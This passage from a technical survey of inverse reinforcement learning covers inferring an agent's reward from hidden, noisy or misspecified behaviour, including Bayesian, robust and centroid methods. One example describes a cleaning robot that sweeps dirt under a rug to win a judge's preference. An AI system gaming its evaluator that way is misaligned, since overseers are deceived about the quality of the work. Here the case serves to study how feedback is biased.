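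They applied it to 75,559 cola purchases by London households between 2015 and 2019. In about 71% of purchases, the household bought the same kind of cola as the time before. The model explains a purchase by the household's taste for each product, its sensitivity to price and its habit of repeating the last choice, all of which can differ between types of household. They fitted the model with one to ten types, separately for low-, middle- and high-income households, and used five as their benchmark because the estimated price responses roughly stopped changing at that number.

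With one type, the model attributes much of the repetition to habit, so households appear too attached to their usual brand to respond much to prices. Among low-income households, it estimates that a permanent 1% rise in the price of regular Pepsi lowers its share of purchases by 0.59%, compared with 2.85% with five types. The estimated immediate response to a temporary rise is 0.13% with one type and 0.80% with five. Across all products and income groups, the one-type model understated these responses by up to about 85%.

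Chen and colleagues then simulated a tax of 25p a litre on regular Coca-Cola and Pepsi. They measured its welfare cost as the one-off payment that would leave a household as well off as before the tax. For low-income households, the estimate was £5.98 with five types, about ten times the estimate with one type. In the other two groups, the five-type estimates were 5.0 and 8.8 times the one-type estimates, so ignoring types understated the cost in all three groups.

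These percentages compare one model with another, because nobody knows the households' true preferences. The estimates also vary with the number of types. In the low-income group, one type with about a quarter of the households accounts for 95% of the total cost, so the result depends heavily on how well the model describes that type. An earlier study's estimate of the average cost of Britain's actual soft-drinks levy, about £4.94, is a reassuring outside comparison.

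### Agents who see less than the observer

An observer can also know more than the agent. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim (2011) infer rewards for agents that act on beliefs about a state they can't see. One of their test problems has two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and what it hears indicates the correct door 85% of the time.

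After one growl from the left, the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door would give an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should listen again. If the second growl also comes from the left, the agent's belief rises to 0.97 and the average reward becomes 6.7. With Choi and Kim's discount factor of 0.75, the best policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two growls. An agent following this policy opens the wrong door about 3% of the time.

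An observer who could see the tiger, and assumed the agent could too, would misread this behaviour. A fully informed agent would open the correct door at once, so the observer would have to conclude that this agent receives a positive reward for listening and only a small penalty for meeting the tiger.

To avoid the mistake, the observer needs a model of the environment that includes how accurate the agent's perceptions are, and either the agent's complete policy or a record of what the agent did and perceived. As Choi and Kim note, Stuart Russell's original 1998 statement of the problem already listed the agent's sensory inputs among the data. If the observer has no record of the growls, it must average the likelihood over everything the agent might have heard, just as it averages over steps hidden by occlusion.

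Even with the right information, the reward remains ambiguous. Choi and Kim show that changing the prize from 10 to 5.68 leaves the best policy unchanged. Changing the reward for listening from −1 to 3.05 produces a different best policy, worth roughly half as much under the true reward, although this altered reward is numerically closer to the true one than the first.

The computation is also harder because beliefs vary continuously and there are infinitely many policies to compare with the agent's. Choi and Kim compare only small departures from the agent's policy. In one navigation problem, there were still more than 10¹⁵ of these, but a theorem about which departures matter reduced the number to 3,260.

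Given the agent's full policy, Choi and Kim's method found rewards that lost no value in four of five test problems. In the fifth, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to sample. The agent's policy was optimal under the learned reward, but the policy computed from that reward lost 13.42 of the 21.11 units that the agent achieved under the true reward. Choi and Kim suggest that their criterion led to a poor choice among the many rewards that fit. When they gave the observer 2,000 trajectories and a short list of features that matched the structure of the true reward, their methods quickly reached the agent's level.

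All of this assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct. Suppose an agent opens a door after a single growl. If the penalty for meeting the tiger is 100, opening the door has a positive expected reward only if the agent's hearing is more than 91% accurate. If its hearing is 85% accurate, the penalty must be less than 57. The agent may therefore be overconfident about its hearing or assign the tiger a smaller penalty, and an observer can't tell which from this choice alone.

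### Judges with a partial view

The same problem arises when people judge behaviour instead of performing it. Suppose a person compares the work of two cleaning robots, and an observer infers the person's reward from the comparisons. The person judging is now the agent. In a common model of such judgements, the log-odds of preferring one result over the other equal the difference in reward between them.

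Suppose a judge values a clean room at 5 and subtracts 0.1 for each minute of waiting. One robot cleans properly in 20 minutes, scoring 3. Another sweeps the dirt under a rug in 10 minutes, scoring −1. A judge who saw everything would prefer the first robot's work 98% of the time. If the judge can't see under the rug and assumes both rooms are clean, the scores become 3 and 4, and the judge prefers the second robot's work 73% of the time.

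More generally, let V be the value of a clean room, and let b be the judge's probability that the quick robot's room is really clean. The log-odds of preferring the quick robot are

$$(bV - 1) - (V - 2) = 1 - (1-b)V$$

An observer who knows the penalty for waiting but assumes that the judge saw the dirt would expect log-odds of 1 − V and therefore estimate the value of a clean room as (1 − b)V. If the judge is completely trusting, the estimate is zero, as though the judge didn't care about dirt. If the judge thinks the quick robot cheats half the time, the estimate is 2.5.

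An observer who knows b can correct the estimate by dividing it by 1 − b, unless the judge is completely trusting. In that case b is 1 and V disappears from the formula, so these comparisons contain no information about how much the judge values a clean room, however many are collected. It would help to let the judge look under the rug.

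## Methods that keep many rewards instead of one

When several rewards fit the observations, an observer can keep all of them instead of choosing one. Bayesian methods assign each reward a probability, while feasible-set methods find all the rewards that fit and defer the choice between them.

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. The observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights θ that describes what the observer believes before seeing any behaviour. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, which describes what the observer should believe afterwards. If some of the behaviour is hidden or noisy, the likelihood of each run is the sum over possible trajectories given earlier:

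$$P(\theta\mid o_1,\dots,o_N)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\tau}P(o_i\mid\tau)\,P(\tau\mid\theta)$$

Here $o_i$ is the set of signals from run i.

### Where the posterior repeats the prior

In the earlier example, the observer sees the agent only when it takes the middle option. Even unlimited data leave two values of θ, 0.962 and −0.962, that predict the record equally well. If the observer's prior is a normal distribution centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the positive value starts out 2.6 times as probable as the negative one. Both values have the same likelihood, so the posterior settles at 72% for the positive value and 28% for the negative one. With a prior centred on −0.5, the same behaviour would lead to the reverse percentages.

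The same thing happens when a whole line of rewards fits. If behaviour depends on θ only through some quantity g(θ), all weights with the same g(θ) have the same likelihood, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the prior. In the earlier example with two redundant features, the option number and the distance from option 2, only θ₁ − θ₂ affects behaviour. Suppose each weight has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlimited complete data fix the difference at 0.96 but leave the sum with its prior distribution, so the posterior for θ₁ still has a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Potential shaping creates one such unconstrained direction for every state.

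### Marginal MAP estimation

Computing a whole posterior is expensive. Suresh and Doshi look only for its highest point, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They call their method marginal MAP because it sums out, or marginalises, the hidden behaviour:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_\theta\Big[\log P(\theta)+\sum_i\log\sum_\tau P(o_i\mid\tau)P(\tau\mid\theta)\Big]$$

At an occluded step, the method also sums over every signal the sensor could have given. The probabilities of these signals add up to 1, so the observation model has no effect and only the policy and the transitions determine which completions are likely.

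The algorithm shortens the sum by searching forwards from the last observation before a gap and backwards from the first one after it, and keeping only the possibilities that both searches reach. In the worst case the work still grows exponentially, but with half the length of the gap.

Hidden Data EM alternates between filling in feature averages and refitting, while marginal MAP directly follows the gradient of the summed likelihood and the prior. With the same behavioural model and no prior, the two methods would stop at the same points, because EM's objective has the same gradient as the summed likelihood at the current weights. Marginal MAP can therefore also get stuck at a local maximum.

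Suresh and Doshi compared the methods on the four-by-four fugitive grid. They added their observation model to Hidden Data EM, which makes this a fairer test than the radio-tracking experiment, where only marginal MAP used the full sensor model. They also included a MAP method that ignores both noise and gaps. Each result was an average over ten batches of ten trajectories. With 10% to 40% of the steps hidden, marginal MAP had the lowest inverse learning error (ILE). As more steps were hidden, its error rose less steeply than Hidden Data EM's, especially with 30% noise. Hidden Data EM was slightly faster.

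The recovered weights were less accurate than the low ILE might suggest. In a test with 30% noise, true weights of −0.5, −1 and 0.1 came out as −0.72, −0.84 and 0.69. The signs and order are right, but the weight on the goal is nearly seven times its true size. The prior may explain part of the advantage over Hidden Data EM, which had no prior, because it centred every weight on −1, close to two of the true values. It can't explain all of the advantage, because the MAP method that ignored noise and gaps used the same prior and did worst.

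The onion-sorting task had 48 states, six features and 12 recordings of a person at work. Marginal MAP again had the lower error, and this time it was more than ten times faster than Hidden Data EM. A robot arm then sorted 50 fake onions with each learned policy:

| | Marginal MAP | Hidden Data EM |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Good onions put in the bin | 2 | 10 |
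| Good onions left on the conveyor | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onions left on the conveyor | 7 | 9 |
| Precision (share of binned onions that were blemished) | 0.92 | 0.615 |
| Recall (share of blemished onions that were binned) | 0.767 | 0.64 |

The robot got 41 onions right with marginal MAP and 31 with Hidden Data EM. It relied on an imperfect vision system in both cases, so some of the mistakes may not have come from the learned rewards.

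Marginal MAP starts from a distribution over rewards but returns only one reward. In the middle-option example with the prior centred on 0.5, the posterior is highest near θ = 0.96. Reporting only that value leaves out the 28% probability that the agent prefers low numbers.

### Signals from other sources

Some signals don't come from the agent. For instance, a camera that tracks a robot's blue gripper may pick up a passer-by's blue shirt. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, Bogert and Doshi (2021) give each signal a hidden label for its source. They also put a prior on the sensor's probabilities, so the observer can start from a rough calibration and revise it during the demonstration. They replace the E-step of Hidden Data EM with sampling over labels, states and actions.

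In a five-by-five grid with 40 signals per step, the method did almost as well as one given the true trajectories, even with 13 other sources of signals. It had a rough guess about each signal's source, which favoured the true source about 80% of the time. When the observer attributed every signal to the agent, error rose rapidly with the number of sources. The method needs a complete list of the possible sources, and its Bayesian part covers only the sensor and the labels. EM still returns a single set of reward weights.

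### Approximating the whole posterior

Ramachandran and Amir estimated the posterior over rewards with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. Their algorithm has to solve the planning problem again for each candidate reward, so it suits only small problems.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of this work by starting from values instead of rewards. Let Q\*(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Finding Q\* from a reward requires planning, but finding the reward from Q\* takes one step:

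$$R(s,a)=Q^{*}(s,a)-\gamma\,E\big[\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\big]$$

Their method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to output a mean and a spread for every Q-value, and a measure of how the values vary together. These define a Gaussian distribution over Q\*, which the equation converts into an approximate Gaussian distribution over rewards. Training balances making the recorded actions probable against keeping the rewards close to the prior. This is variational inference, which chooses a distribution close to the true posterior from a convenient family.

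The resulting uncertainty comes from the shortage of demonstrations and from the ambiguity that would remain with unlimited demonstrations. It does not include errors in the behavioural model, which assumes that the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$ and that β is known.

Bajgar and colleagues checked the approximation on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps each. The 90% intervals from QVIRL contained the true reward in 90% of squares, compared with 89% for a slow sampling method and 52% for an earlier variational method. The demonstrations covered at most 25 squares, so most of the intervals depended heavily on the prior. The true rewards were drawn at random from a Gaussian, which suits a Gaussian prior. If a person's reward does not resemble the observer's prior, the intervals for unvisited squares could be wrong, and the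 observer could not tell from the demonstrations.

Keeping a posterior lets the observer plan cautiously. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, planning for QVIRL's average reward scored 70.8 under the true reward. Planning for the worst 10% of cases lowered this to 66.9 and improved the outcome in those cases only from 49.0 to 49.7. The posterior was more useful for deciding what to observe next. When the observer could choose the starting squares of new demonstrations, QVIRL learned almost as quickly as the sampling method.

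Bajgar and colleagues ran these tests, and others on a simulated lunar lander, motorway driving and two Atari games, using recorded states and actions. They didn't test the method on occluded or noisy records, and extending it to them would take some work. When the data are complete, the transition probabilities are the same for every reward, so they cancel from the posterior. They no longer cancel when steps are hidden, because they help determine which completions are likely. Hidden data can also produce a posterior with two separate peaks, as in the middle-option example, but a Gaussian has only one.

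### Choosing for the worst case

An observer who has no credible prior can simply keep the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the data. But a robot that has to act needs a decision. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever limits the worst possible loss:

$$x^{*}\in\arg\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;L(r,x)$$

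Here $\mathcal R$ is the feasible set, x is the choice, such as a policy or a prediction, and L(r,x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward.

Suppose a robot has to pick one option on behalf of the agent in the middle-option example. The feasible rewards are θ times the option's number, with θ equal to 0.962 or −0.962. The loss is the reward that the robot misses by not picking the best option:

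| Robot's choice | Loss if θ = 0.962 | Loss if θ = −0.962 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 0 | 1.92 | 0 | 1.92 |
| Option 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

A robot that knew the reward would pick option 2 or option 0, depending on the reward. The robust choice is option 1, which is best under neither reward. Tossing a coin between options 0 and 2 has the same average loss as option 1. A Bayesian observer who gives the positive value a probability of 72% would pick option 2, with an expected loss of 0.53. Both observers have the same record, so their choices differ only because of the prior and the decision rule.

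The rule also applies to predictions. If the feasible rewards put some quantity between m and M, the robust prediction is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2. The agent's preference for option 2 over option 0 is either 1.92 or −1.92, so the robust prediction is 0, with a possible error of 1.92. No feasible reward gives a preference of 0, since θ = 0 predicts the wrong share of middle choices. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a robust reward can lie outside the feasible set. Predicting 0 limits the observer's error, but it is not evidence that the agent is indifferent.

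In the paper's example, a simulated person called Alice values three objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the observer has to predict how strongly she prefers one driving policy to another. Six pieces of evidence, including one demonstration and several comparisons, limited the strength of this preference to between −0.62 and 1.02. The robust prediction was 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82, and the true answer was 0.39. An observer who picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The range included both negative and positive values, so the main practical benefit was a warning that six pieces of evidence were too few to tell which policy Alice preferred.

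Predictions of this kind require solving two convex problems, one for m and one for M. Choosing a policy for a new environment is much harder in general. The observer also has to limit the size of the rewards, because otherwise the worst-case loss can be infinite. The choice of limit affects the answer.

### Averaging over the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider the worst-case rule too cautious for many purposes and minimise the average loss instead:

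$$\hat\pi\in\arg\min_{\pi}\int_{\mathcal R}w(r)\,\big[V^{*}(r)-V^{\pi}(r)\big]\,dr$$

$V^{\pi}(r)$ is the value of policy π in the new environment under reward r, V\*(r) is the best achievable value there, and w(r) is the weight on reward r. Because V\*(r) doesn't depend on π and $V^{\pi}(r)$ is linear in r, the observer can average the rewards using these weights, then plan once for the average. When all rewards in the set have equal weight, this average is called the centroid.

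Weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally favours some policies before the observer has seen any behaviour. Suppose an agent has three actions. One leads to state X and the other two lead to state Y, and the agent can never leave either state. With γ = 0.9, the reward in the final state matters far more than the reward for the action. If the rewards are random, X is better than Y about half the time, so the action leading to X is best in about 48% of cases and each of the others in about 26%.

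To remove this bias, Lazzati and Metelli limit the values and the differences between actions instead of the rewards. Every policy is then compatible with an equally large set of rewards, except policies that make some action too improbable. For a soft-optimal agent, the centroid is log π(a|s), up to a shift and rescaling. This is because the limits are symmetric around zero, so the free numbers v(s) in the earlier formula for compatible rewards average to zero, leaving only log π(a|s).

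For the two-state agent, this gives the first of the two rewards compared earlier, which mildly penalises switching. If the behavioural model is right, a robot that plans with the centroid in the original environment will behave optimally under the true reward. With the broken switch, the robot would stay in A. If the second reward were the true one, that policy would earn a discounted reward of 7.8 from A, while the best policy would earn 83.9. The centroid is a reasonable compromise, but it adds no evidence about which reward the agent has.

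It also takes very little computation. In the soft-optimal case, the observer only counts how often the agent takes each action in each state, and doesn't need the transition probabilities until it plans for the new environment. The theory first assumes that the policy is known, and then that it is estimated from complete trajectories.

### Demonstrators who all make mistakes

Feasible sets usually rely on the agent being optimal, or irrational in a precisely specified way. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, need only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses. Let $d_k$ list the share of discounted time that demonstrator k spends on each state-action pair, and let $\varepsilon_k$ be the limit. The feasible set is

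$$\mathcal R=\bigcap_k\Big\{r:\ \max_{d}\,r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\le\varepsilon_k\Big\}$$

where d ranges over all achievable patterns of behaviour. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set.

Suppose a task has three decisions, each worth 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Three demonstrators each get a different decision wrong, and the observer knows that none of them loses more than 1. Under a reward that reverses the first decision and leaves the other two unchanged, the demonstrator who got the second decision wrong would have made two mistakes and lost 2. The observer can therefore use the demonstrations to rule out that reward, even though none of the demonstrators is optimal.

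Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible behaviour under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Maximum entropy gives higher rewards to common behaviour, and most demonstrators were wrong about any given portal.

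They also trained a language model on arithmetic problems from five demonstrators who could each use one of five tools. The learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

These results depend on more than the feasible set, because it always contains a constant reward. To choose one reward, Kim and colleagues maximise the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. The choice of baseline is therefore a further assumption, as are the limits $\varepsilon_k$, which the observer may have to guess. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and one that is too high leaves the set large.

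### Costs, assumptions and incomplete records

| Method | What it returns | Hidden or noisy records | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal MAP | One reward | Handles both | Known sensor and transition probabilities | Summing over completions and repeated planning |
| Nuisance-signal model | One reward | Handles both | Complete list of signal sources | Sampling in every round of EM |
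| QVIRL | Approximate posterior | Uses recorded states and actions | Prior and known β | Training a neural network |
| Robust choice | Worst-case decision and its maximum loss | Uses complete data | Valid limits on the reward | Two convex problems for a prediction, often much more for a policy |
| Centroid | Average reward | Uses complete data | Policy known or estimated | Counting actions, then planning once |
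| Imperfect demonstrators | Feasible set, then one reward | Uses complete data | Valid limits on each demonstrator's loss | A linear programme, with 2,400 variables for the portal grid |

The methods that keep many rewards use complete records, while those designed for incomplete records return only one reward. Running one kind after the other is risky. Suppose an observer uses the camera that is right 80% of the time and treats its reported shares of 0.167, 0.275 and 0.558 as the agent's policy. In this one-step problem, the soft-optimal model fixes the rewards up to a constant, so every reward in the feasible set puts option 2 above option 0 by log(0.558/0.167), or 1.21. The true difference is 1.92, so the set excludes the true reward, and a worst-case choice over the set gives no protection.

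The observer can avoid this by keeping every reward whose policy, passed through the observation model, predicts the sensor's readings. For this camera, that recovers the difference of 1.92.

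## How far a recovered reward shows what the agent prefers

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the agent's true reward and could compare it with the learned one number by number. Bogert and colleagues chose not to, because they regard rewards with the same optimal policy as equivalent. They use inverse learning error (ILE) instead, which they take from Choi and Kim:

$$\text{ILE} = \sum_s \big|V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi_L}(s)\big|$$

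Here π\* is the agent's optimal policy, π_L is the optimal policy for the learned reward, and both values are calculated with the true reward. Mistakes therefore count for more in states where they lose more value. Comparing the learned and true rewards numerically can mislead, as it would have in Choi and Kim's tiger problem, where an altered reward that was numerically closer to the true one led to a worse policy.

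A learned reward with an ILE of zero in one environment may still differ considerably from the agent's own. In the earlier two-state example, suppose the agent's true reward gives a large gain for leaving A and a larger penalty for returning, but the observer recovers the reward that mildly penalises switching. The best policy under either reward is to stay put, so the ILE is zero. If the switch in A then breaks, the ILE rises to 143, although neither reward has changed.

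ILE also doesn't measure how strongly a reward favours the best policy. A learned reward that is the true one divided by a thousand still scores zero, the best possible score. If the learned reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal for it, and the score depends on how the software breaks ties. Nobody can compute ILE for a person, because that requires knowing the person's true reward. When Bogert and colleagues learned rewards from people, they gave the learned reward to a robot and watched how well it did the job.

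### Sorting balls without seeing the grip

The person in this experiment sorted 24 balls into two bins. Six hard black balls and six soft red ones belonged in the first bin, and six hard white balls and six soft green ones belonged in the second. The soft balls were clay and stood in for ripe fruit, so the person had to handle them gently. Motion-capture cameras tracked the person's arm and a video camera recorded the balls, but nothing measured the force of the grip.

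People take longer on average to grab or release a ball gently, so the timing gave some information about the grip. Bogert and colleagues included the duration of the previous action in the state so that, in EM, a slow movement could count as evidence of a gentle grip. Their reward had 12 features, three for each of the four types of ball: putting it in the first bin, putting it in the second, and handling it gently.

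Each method learned from one run by one person, and a small robot arm then sorted 24 balls using the learned reward. The control method was ordinary maximum entropy with the grip included in the record. The arm moved equally fast with either grip but was more likely to drop a ball it held gently (17%, against 11% with a firm grip, in the researchers' model), so without a reward for gentleness it had a reason to grip firmly.

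| Method | Correctly sorted | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, ignoring the grip | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| IRL\* | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Hidden Data EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Control that saw the grip | 23 | 1 | 0 |

The method that ignored the grip gave gentle handling a weight of zero for every type, so the arm gripped everything firmly and damaged 11 of the 12 clay balls. IRL\* learned to be gentle with the red balls but not the green ones, and was needlessly gentle with the hard balls. EM led to the same choice of bin and grip as the control for every type. One run per method is a small test, but the difference between 11 damaged balls and none is large, and the learned policies explain it.

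The weights agree much less well than the policies:

| Feature | Hidden Data EM | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Handling soft red balls gently | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Handling soft green balls gently | 0.0109 | 0.4991 |
| Putting soft red balls in the first bin | 0.1033 | 0.0001 |
| Putting soft green balls in the second bin | 0.1647 | 0.00006 |

Each method's 12 weights add up to about 1, so only their ratios are informative. EM gives gentle handling 34 times as much weight for red balls as for green ones, while the control gives it equal weight for both. For green balls, EM gives the right bin 15 times as much weight as gentle handling, while the control gives gentle handling thousands of times as much weight as the right bin. If we read these weights as preferences, EM's suggest the person hardly minded squashing green balls. The control is no better a guide, since its weights suggest the person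 hardly cared about sorting, which was the task.

The difference could easily have changed the robot's behaviour. Suppose, for simplicity, that the robot tries each ball once and collects each reward at most once. Under the EM weights, a gentle grip on a green ball is worth 0.0109 + 0.83 × 0.1647 = 0.1476, and a firm grip is worth 0.89 × 0.1647 = 0.1466. If the robot dropped 18% of gently held balls instead of 17%, the firm grip would be worth more and the robot would start damaging green balls. Under the control weights, it would use the gentle grip whatever the drop rate.

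### Which errors in the behavioural model are tolerable

EM and the control at least assumed the same link between reward and behaviour. If the assumed link is wrong, the learned reward can be wrong even when the observer knows the agent's policy exactly, and the calculation does not reveal the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward need not be the agent's own.

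Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the behavioural model are tolerable. Let f be the model the observer assumes and g the rule the agent follows, where both turn a reward into a policy. An agent with reward R produces the policy g(R), and the observer looks for a reward R̂ such that f(R̂) = g(R). For the error to be tolerable, every such R̂ must be equivalent to R. They also require that f can produce every policy that g can, since otherwise the observer may find no reward that fits. Finally, if the agent did follow f, every reward that fits its policy would have to be equivalent to R.

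Strict equivalence requires R̂ and R to rank all policies in the same order. To meet this standard, an observer who assumes the soft-optimal model can be wrong only about the weight on entropy, an error that only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about experts who are more or less random than the observer assumes. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann-rational model, in which each action's probability is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, can likewise be wrong only about β.

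A looser standard requires only that R̂ and R have the same optimal policies. Under this standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any agent that takes every action with nonzero probability and whose most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. A model of perfect optimality tolerates no errors under either standard.

Even a soft-optimal agent can fail the looser test. Suppose that at the earlier taxi junction the direct route is worth 0.5 more than either of the two routes on the branch. Because the branch offers two routes, it still has the higher soft value, and a soft-optimal driver takes it 55% of the time. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that the branch led to a better route.

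People's systematic mistakes cause similar problems. In a grid example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did.

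The observer can also be wrong about the agent's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product and buys the one in flashy packaging. An observer who thinks the shopper compared the two properly will infer a taste for flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst, under their true reward, of the options the observer thinks they had, and the observer infers something close to the opposite reward.

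### Small errors in the observed policy

Ignoring occlusion or trusting a faulty sensor has the same effect as assuming the wrong behavioural model. Suppose the agent follows f exactly, but a sensor with error matrix M records its actions. The observed policy is then g(R) = M f(R), and an observer who trusts the sensor interprets it as f(R). Deleting hidden steps also distorts the policy. If trees hid 30% of the occasions when the three-option agent took option 2, and the observer deleted them, the apparent share of option 2 would fall from 0.655 to 0.571 and the fitted θ from 0.96 to 0.74.

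Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model g a δ-perturbation of another model f if their policies for the same reward are never more than δ apart. They prove that f keeps the error in the recovered reward within ε under every such perturbation exactly when any two rewards more than ε apart give policies under f that are more than δ apart. They then show that no continuous behavioural model meets this condition for any ε below 1, using the STARC distance described earlier to compare rewards. A tiny change in the policy can therefore reverse the inferred preferences.

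A small error in the observed shares can make a weak preference appear reversed. With θ = 0.01, the three-option agent's shares are 0.330, 0.333 and 0.337, and with θ = −0.01 they are the same numbers in reverse order. These two agents have opposite preferences, but their shares for any option differ by at most 0.007. A larger sensor error can make a stronger preference appear reversed. Suppose the earlier sensor, which reports option 2 on 30% of the occasions when the agent takes option 1, records the choices of an agent with θ = −0.1. The observed mean is then 1.03 instead of 0.93, and the observer fits θ = 0.05.

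Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof depends on rewards very close to zero, which few agents are likely to have. If the observer can rule such rewards out, the result no longer applies in this form. The same sensor would exaggerate the preference of an agent with θ = 0.96, but not reverse it.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They do prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can cause a very large error in the reward weights. But their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a further condition, they bound the average squared error:

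$$E\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here θ\* is the true weights, $\tilde\theta$ is the fitted weights, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's policy π\* diverges from the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ at the true weights. The condition is that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the weights, curves downwards at a rate of at least c.

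With unlimited data, only the assumed model has to meet this condition, so we can check the bound on the camera that is right 80% of the time. If θ lies between −0.96 and 0.96, c is about 0.44. The divergence between the reported and true behaviour is 0.030, so the error in θ can be at most 0.37, and the actual error was 0.34. Hong and colleagues also found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward in grid worlds and a lunar-lander game, including in tests with human demonstrations.

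The two papers mainly differ in how they measure error. By Hong and colleagues' measure, θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01 are almost identical, while the STARC distance between them is 1, the maximum. Hong and colleagues' measure is reasonable for an observer who wants to know roughly how strong a preference is, but an estimate with a small error by this measure can still get the direction of a weak preference wrong. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine the reward uniquely, which Skalse and Abate object is usually false.

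### The wrong discount factor or dynamics

Skalse and Abate also prove that an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can leave the learned reward at a STARC distance of about 0.5 or more from the true reward. For the discount factor, this holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

The cause is potential shaping, which cancels only at the right discount factor. Suppose the two-state agent has γ = 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer may return a reward that includes a potential w, and at the agent's real discount factor part of it remains:

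$$\big[w(s)-0.91\,E\,w(s')\big]-\big[w(s)-0.9\,E\,w(s')\big] = -0.01\,E\,w(s')$$

If w is 1,000 in A and 0 in B, every action that leads to A has a penalty of 10. A robot that plans with this reward at γ = 0.9 will leave A and never return, although the agent's best policy is to stay. If w is 10 in A, the penalty is 0.1 and the robot stays. A justified limit on the size of the reward can therefore make a small error harmless.

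Errors in the dynamics work the same way. In the earlier example of a slipping move, the changes to the reward cancel for the agent only if the observer has the slip probability exactly right.

### Goals and biases

Since the behavioural model matters so much, learning it from the same behaviour as the reward would help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate the two. A planner, in their terms, is the rule that turns an agent's reward into its policy, and it includes all the agent's biases. A planner and a reward explain a policy if the planner produces that policy from that reward.

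Any reward can then explain any policy, because a planner may ignore its reward altogether. If a fugitive runs to safety, there are at least three absurd explanations:

- It wants nothing and follows a fixed list of moves.
- It receives a reward for each move on the list and takes whatever pays best immediately.
- It receives a penalty for each move on the list and always takes the worst move available.

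The sensible explanation is that the fugitive values safety and plans fairly well, but the same behaviour would also result if it hated safety and planned extremely badly. More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Without further assumptions, whatever a robot does on the agent's behalf, there is a reward consistent with the agent's behaviour under which the robot's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

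When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must be able to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The three absurd explanations need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are close to the minimum length. The mirror image is only two minus signs longer than the original, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between them either.

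They also conjecture, without proof, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. One argument is that human biases are intricate. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that people disagree about what is rational. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because intricate biases also make the behaviour complicated. If a person's goals and biases produce their behaviour, describing those goals and biases may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. Even then, the sensible explanation would be only slightly simpler than the absurd ones and no simpler than its mirror image.

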